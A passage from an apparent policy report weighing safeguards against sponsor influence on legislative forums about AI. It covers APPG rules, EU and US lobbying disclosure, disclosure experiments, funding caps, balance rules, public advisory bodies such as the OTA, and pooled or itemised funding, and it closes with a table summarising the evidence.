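Other sponsors left the system. In March 2024, weeks before the rules took effect, the consultancy College Green Group renamed its three APPGs, on housing, regeneration and corporate responsibility, "parliamentary liaison groups". The term has no official meaning, and the groups dropped Parliament's portcullis logo, as Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported. College Green had earned more than £1 million from running APPGs over four years. Tommy Sheppard, a Scottish National Party MP who had sat on the standards committee, called the change an attempt at "faux legitimacy". College Green did not answer questions about it.

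By the following year there were at least six such groups, now usually called policy liaison groups, according to Byline Times' *The Parliamentary Funding Loophole Allowing Murdoch To Dodge Scrutiny*. Some name their funders but not the amounts, and others appear to name nobody. None of the groups Byline Times lists is about AI, and they are few compared with the more than 400 registered groups. But they show how easily an operator can leave the register. It gives up the right to call its group parliamentary and to book rooms, but an MP can still host its meetings.

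The UK's lobbying register covers only consultants, who make up about 4 per cent of lobbyists, so Google's own staff need not appear on it. In March 2026 the government asked the new Ethics and Integrity Commission for a review, as *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026) announced. In July the Commission recommended that in-house lobbyists should register too, and suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000, according to *The lobbying review* (2026) by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption. These proposals deal only with lobbying of government, and the charity suggested that Parliament should consider separately how to record the lobbying of its own members. The Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in Geoghegan's *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (2026) that the government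 had not replied by 24 November.

### Can a warning correct biased advice?

Disclosing a conflict of interest is meant to help people allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether it does in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, while advisers could study it closely and then suggested a value to an estimator. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when their estimator guessed high. Only some estimators learned that their adviser earned more for high guesses.

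| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Estimators' average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 | $2 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 | $3 |
| A high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 | $6 |

Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed, so the estimators' guesses still rose. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or may do so to offset the discount they expect. With disclosure, the estimators earned less and the advisers earned more.

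An MP at an evidence session is in a very different position from a student estimating the value of coins. The MP can check a claim with a rival expert, and a consultancy with a reputation to protect has reason not to exaggerate. In the later *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure made advisers more likely to avoid conflicts of interest when they could choose whether to take them on. Disclosure may therefore do more to discourage conflicts than to correct the resulting advice. If a sponsor withdraws to avoid being named, the register will not show that disclosure worked.

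Neither experiment covers agenda-setting. A legislator who knows that Deloitte pays for a forum can treat Deloitte's speaker with caution, but still can't tell which topics the forum left out. About 3 per cent of the sessions in the AI group's programmes were on catastrophic risks, and a newcomer given a full list of sponsors would not have known what was missing.

### Disclosure in Brussels and Washington

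In December 2022 Belgian police arrested several people, including Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the European Parliament, over alleged bribes from Qatar and Morocco. Kaili and both governments deny wrongdoing. No AI company was implicated, but the scandal led Parliament to change rules that also apply to companies. Its president, Roberta Metsola, proposed 14 reforms, and MEPs agreed to publish their meetings with lobbyists and with diplomats from outside the EU. In 2025 Parliament extended this requirement to its staff, according to Eunews' *European Parliament cracks down on meetings between officials and lobbyists* (2025).

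Other promised reforms were less successful. A ban on "friendship groups", in which MEPs meet the representatives of a foreign country, did not happen, according to Transparency International EU's *Qatargate one year on* (2025). After the scandal, MEPs submitted 67 per cent of their travel declarations late without penalty, according to the same organisation's *Qatargate's first anniversary*. The European Ombudsman warned that MEPs would still largely police themselves, EU Reporter reported. An ethics body for the EU institutions was still not operating three years on, and Transparency International EU blamed obstruction by the European People's Party and far-right groups in *Three years since Qatargate*. Transparency International campaigns for these reforms and judges them strictly, but the late declarations are on record.

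The EU Transparency Register had deeper gaps. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that lobbyists had to register only for certain activities and only to meet the most senior staff. Belga News Agency's *Court of Auditors warns of inadequate rules for lobbyists at European institutions* reported that they could meet anyone below director-general, which means most officials, without registering. The auditors also saw a risk that NGOs with outside funding would not disclose its source. That matters for AI because companies and wealthy donors both fund think tanks. The European Court of Auditors' *Lobbying lawmakers* added that the Ombudsman had criticised the register's staff for failing to investigate complaints properly.

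Later that year the Commission told more than 1,400 officials to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish their meetings and the minutes. Of the disclosure rules covered here, this one had the clearest measured effect. Kergueno found that 4,112 organisations joined the register in 2025, up from a few hundred a year in the past. The Commission logged about 1,600 meetings a month between December 2024 and April 2026, at least three times the earlier rate. Parliament logged about 64,000 meetings in the whole of its previous term, and then nearly as many in under two years. However, MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

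NGOs' share of visitors stayed at 16 per cent as more officials reported their meetings, and 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access represented corporate interests. The disclosure rule made this imbalance easier to see but did not reduce it. It might still help in the longer run if journalists and voters use the data to pressure officials, but 17 months is too short to tell.

The United States tightened its lobbying law in 2007, after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff went to prison for defrauding clients and corrupting officials. Lobbyists had to report every quarter instead of every six months, and the maximum civil fine rose to $200,000. The number of registered lobbyists then fell from nearly 15,000 to around 12,000 by the mid-2010s. Some people stopped lobbying, but others could stay off the register by lobbying slightly less, because people need not register for a client if lobbying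 takes up less than 20 per cent of the time they work for that client. A former senator who advises an AI company on strategy and makes a few calls can stay under that limit.

The First Amendment limits how far Congress can regulate lobbying. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law only after reading it narrowly, as covering direct communication with members of Congress. A requirement to register sponsored conferences or think-tank reports would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The free-speech objection also matters outside the courts, because a rule broad enough to cover every company-funded briefing would also cover a patients' group that writes to its senator.

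### Bans and caps

Chris Bryant, who chaired the Committee on Standards during its inquiry, proposed barring commercial operators from running APPGs. The committee dropped the idea after finding little support in either House for banning or tightly restricting outside secretariats, which many members considered invaluable. The government also argued that heavy rules might lead groups to deregister. The College Green case suggests this risk is real, since three groups deregistered to avoid much lighter rules, but it is also a reason to extend the rules to unregistered groups.

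A ban on operators would affect AI forums unevenly. It would almost certainly remove iNHouse Communications, the consultancy that runs the data centres group, but Google and ARK Data Centres could then pay a trade association or charity to run the group instead. Big Innovation Centre might escape the ban because it calls itself a think tank, though it sells partnerships to companies. A ban would have to cover funders to change who influences the agenda, but that would also exclude university spin-outs, small technology firms and other businesses with knowledge that MPs want.

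The House banned secretariats that foreign governments provide or fund, but a breach came to light within two years. APPG Secretariat Services, the secretariat of the group on defence technology, took money from RUK Advanced Systems, a company that the Israeli government controls. The group's chair, the newly elected Conservative MP Neil Shastri-Hurst, had left the checks on funders to the secretariat. He reported himself, returned the payment and resigned as chair. According to a summary of the Committee on Standards' *4th Report* (2025), the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards counted 42 breaches, but the committee of MPs and lay members that decides such cases counted one. The committee asked for a written apology and promised to review the clarity of the rules in 2026.

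The ban worked in that case, since the money went back, but only because the MP came forward. State ownership is also easier to check than a "commercial interest in AI rules", which most large firms have. The ban does not cover foreign companies that aren't state-owned. In May 2026 an MP asked whether lobbyists who run APPGs could take money from overseas, and the answer in Hansard restated the rule about governments. An American AI developer could still pay for an APPG's secretariat.

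Sponsors have adapted to the American limits on trips paid for by organisations that employ lobbyists. The pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC has an affiliated charity, the American Israel Education Foundation, which employs no lobbyists and legally and publicly takes members of the House to Israel for about a week. An AI company could not copy this arrangement exactly, because a charity must pursue charitable purposes, but a foundation with company donors could run a study tour of laboratories.

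A cap would limit each sponsor's share without excluding anyone. If no sponsor could pay more than 20 per cent of a secretariat's cost, each sponsored group would need at least five payers. The AI group would easily have met the cap in 2024 if its 19 sponsors paid similar amounts, but the data centres group, with two, would fail. No legislature seems to have tested such a cap on its policy forums. A company could get round it by paying through subsidiaries or a trade association. Enforcing it would also require the register to show each sponsor's share.

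### Balanced panels and conflicts of interest

Balance rules act directly on the programme. In the six-session forum imagined earlier, sponsors who chose half of the speakers raised the innovation framing's share of talks from 33 to 67 per cent. If a rule let them choose only one speaker in four, they would fill six of the 24 talks, and the other 18 would be split equally among the three framings. The innovation framing's share would then be 50 per cent. Half the distortion would remain, because balancing the other speakers does not offset the sponsors' choices.

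Rules on balanced membership are usually vague. The European Commission's 2016 rules for its expert groups required balanced membership as far as possible. In 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group on AI in which about half the members represented business. The rules did not settle whether balance meant an even split between industry and everyone else, as officials could argue, or counting industry as one interest among many, as a civil rights group would.

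The United States has a stronger law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees that advise the executive branch to be fairly balanced in their points of view and generally to meet in public. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that it applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which had been meeting in private. The commission then opened its meetings, but its membership and its emphasis on competition with China stayed the same. The Act does not apply to advice that Congress seeks for itself, so Chuck Schumer could hold the AI Insight Forums in private.

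Conflict-of-interest rules screen experts by who pays them rather than by their views. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose AI models and alert the Commission to systemic risks. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models and publish a declaration of interests. Rules from March 2025 allow up to 60 members. A separate advisory forum must balance commercial and non-commercial members. Companies can therefore speak in the forum but cannot sit on the panel. This division is clearer than the one in the AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted while developers had their own workshops.

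The panel's rule has a gap that matters for the sponsors in this field. "Provider" covers those who develop AI systems and put them on the market. It may not cover a lawyer whose firm advises such companies or an academic whose laboratory hopes for their grants, though the declaration of interests should reveal these ties. The panel advises officials, so any effect on MEPs would be indirect.

The best measurements come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose outside committees vote on whether it should approve drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings and found that at least one voter or adviser had declared a financial conflict at 73 per cent of them. Excluding conflicted members' votes would have made most results less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts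 of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers almost 1,400 members over 15 years. Compared with members without ties, those with ties only to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias.

This fits the idea that a forum with one or two sponsors carries more risk than a forum with many. The comparison is limited because rival drug makers want opposite votes on a single product, while the AI group's sponsors could all want the same thing, such as more adoption and no pause in development. In that case, having many sponsors would offer little protection. The FDA data could also reflect selection, since companies may recruit experts who already like their drugs.

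Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the expertise available to a panel. The problem is worse in AI than in medicine, because most of the people who have trained the largest models work for the companies that sell them, and many academics have been paid by those companies. A panel that excluded all of them would have no first-hand knowledge of the systems it was judging. The EU's approach, in which companies give evidence and independent experts write the conclusions, seems the most sensible compromise, but nobody has yet compared its results with those of a panel that mixes industry and independent experts.

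Balance is hard to enforce among witnesses as well as members. Disclosure can reveal an imbalance. Spotlight on Corruption found that 92 per cent of the British business department's meetings under the previous government were with corporations and 2 per cent with civil society. It recommends that departments seek out the groups they rarely hear from. APPGs could do the same, but the rules don't cover the range of their speakers. For an AI group, a modest requirement of one session a year on each of the three themes would have put catastrophic risk on the programme. It would also have let Parliament's authorities decide which subjects to include, and their next list might leave out a risk that nobody has noticed yet.

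### Advice that the public pays for

A legislature can also reduce its need for sponsors by producing its own briefings. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, writes short briefings for both Houses, and outside experts review them before publication. POST may consult companies, but they don't pay for the work. Doctoral students on fellowships, which research funders often support, draft many of the briefings, so POST costs little but has limited capacity. Written briefings also can't replace the meetings with ministers and the receptions that forums organize.

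The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, made up of 27 MEPs, commissions studies from universities and research institutes. It set up a centre for AI in 2019. MEPs choose the subjects, which protects the agenda from sponsors but not from the majority's preferences. The contractors may have industry clients, so the panel still needs conflict-of-interest rules.

The most ambitious body of this kind was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s with a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. It published about 750 reports, and its project advisory panels included people from industry, universities and public interest groups. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they closed it in 1995 as part of a promise to cut Congress's own budget. Some conservatives also thought it leaned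 left, particularly after its sceptical reports on missile defence. Supporters have tried several times to revive it, without success.

The OTA cost about $22 million in its last year, perhaps $45 million in today's money, which is roughly a third of what clients paid Washington lobbyists for AI work in 2025. Cost is therefore a weak objection in the United States. It is a stronger one for Britain's APPGs. There are about 441 of them, so even a £20,000 public grant to each would total £8.8 million a year, and many taxpayers would question paying for a group on jazz.

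Two other bodies have taken over some of the OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, and the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has assessed AI in several fields. Neither routinely spends a year or two examining a technology and setting out policy options, as the OTA did. That pace would be a handicap with AI, since a report begun before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would have needed rewriting before publication.

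It is hard to know how closing the OTA affected legislators' attention, because the number of think tanks and lobbyists in Washington was already growing and the closure coincided with cuts to committee staff. The best indirect evidence comes from Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), a field experiment in a US state legislature. Legislators randomly assigned to receive a briefing on a bill were markedly more likely to co-sponsor it. Briefings can therefore influence legislators, whoever pays for them, which supports public provision and justifies the scrutiny that sponsored briefings get. However, the experiment did not concern AI, and state legislators may be easier to influence than members of Congress because they have fewer staff.

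A publicly funded office may avoid subjects that annoy the legislators it advises, because they control its budget, much as a forum's secretariat may avoid subjects that annoy its sponsors. The US Office of Technology Assessment was careful to balance its panels and still lost its funding after the majority in Congress changed.

### Pooled money and itemised shares

Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and somebody else decides how to spend it, so no payment is tied to a particular programme. The European Internet Forum does this in part, by charging membership fees and refusing sponsorship for single events, but its members also help to shape the agenda. Pooling protects the agenda only if the companies that pay have no part in setting it.

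The Health Effects Institute in Boston is the best example of safeguards for industry-funded research. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency have shared its core costs since 1980, and an independent board chooses which air pollution research to fund. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles to early death, and the institute commissioned a reanalysis. Its report in 2000 broadly confirmed the original findings, even though those findings supported rules that would cost its industry funders money. One case can't show how often an institute like this would publish results that hurt its funders. Both sides had also agreed in advance on a question that data could answer, an advantage AI forums lack because deciding which risks deserve legislators' time is partly a question of values.

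Blind funding goes further by hiding donors' names from the people who spend the money. British political parties tried it in the 1990s, when blind trusts paid for some politicians' offices. The Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended abolishing them in 1998. Donors could tell the politician what they had given, so that only the public wouldn't know. A law passed in 2000 requires parties to refuse money from donors they can't identify. Big Innovation Centre's partners would be hard to keep anonymous because they sit on the advisory board. A blind fund could work for an AI forum only if sponsors lost their seats, receptions and right to publicise the sponsorship, and few might then pay. A compulsory levy on large AI developers would avoid that problem but need legislation.

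Itemising each company's payment towards a secretariat is the least demanding reform. Groups that take cash directly already itemise it. The individual amounts are currently undisclosed for both the AI group and the defence technology group. Byline Times reports that the defence technology group has had £61,000 of support from funders ranging from a housebuilder to Lockheed Martin.

Publishing the amounts would take little extra work, because a secretariat that sends invoices already knows them. A threshold would spare charities from listing minor gifts. Donors' privacy is a fairer objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities tell the state who their major donors were, because it might deter people from giving. That reasoning matters most for individuals who support unpopular causes. It gives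 little reason to protect Google, which is paying for access to legislators and is already named on the register.

Itemised shares would help researchers more than legislators at first. Researchers could see when one sponsor's share rose sharply and check whether the agenda changed. Without itemised shares, nobody can test whether a cap works or compare concentrated funding with dispersed funding. The Scottish Parliament has considered changes to the code for its cross-party groups (*Code of Conduct changes*, 2026), and Westminster's review of APPG rules is also an opportunity to introduce itemised shares. An itemised register would still rely on self-reporting. Transparency International UK's *Lifting the Lid on Lobbying* (2025) counted 39 loopholes in lobbying rules across the UK, and noted that lawmakers in England, Scotland and Wales may keep a conflict of interest as long as they declare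 it.

### What people have measured

The safeguards in the upper half of the table have some measured effect, though it is often small or unwelcome. The evidence for those in the lower half is reasoning or single cases. No study has measured how any of these safeguards affects the attention legislators give to different AI risks.

| Safeguard | Result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured effects** | | |
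| UK rules for APPGs (2024) | Registered groups fell from 722 to 444 in a month, and stood at about 441 in 2025 | Hit small charities; some groups left the register |
| EU duty to meet only registered lobbyists and publish meetings | Logged Commission meetings at least tripled; NGOs' share stayed at 16 per cent | Shows an imbalance without correcting it |
| Telling people about an adviser's conflict | Advice became more biased in the laboratory; advisers avoided conflicts when they could | Cannot reveal topics left off an agenda |
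| Excluding experts with conflicts | Would have narrowed votes on FDA committees without reversing any | Loses expertise |
| Independent briefings | Raised co-sponsorship in one state legislature | Sponsored briefings may work just as well |
| **Plausible only** | | |
| Ban on foreign-government secretariats | One known breach, which the MP reported himself | Does not cover foreign companies |
| Ban on commercial secretariats | Never tried in the UK | Sponsors could pay a charity instead |
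| Cap on each sponsor's share | Untested; FDA votes suggest that ties to rival firms do less harm | Sponsors may all want the same thing |
| Balance rules for panels and speakers | The EU's expert group on AI was still about half business | Nobody agrees what counts as balance |
| Permanent public advice body | The OTA lasted over 20 years; its effect on attention is unknown | Legislators can abolish it |
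| Pooled funding | The Health Effects Institute published findings that its funders disliked | Payers may want a say in return |
| Blind funding | British parties' blind trusts failed | Donors can reveal themselves |
| Itemised sponsor shares | In use for cash gifts to APPGs, but not for secretariats | Depends on honest reporting |
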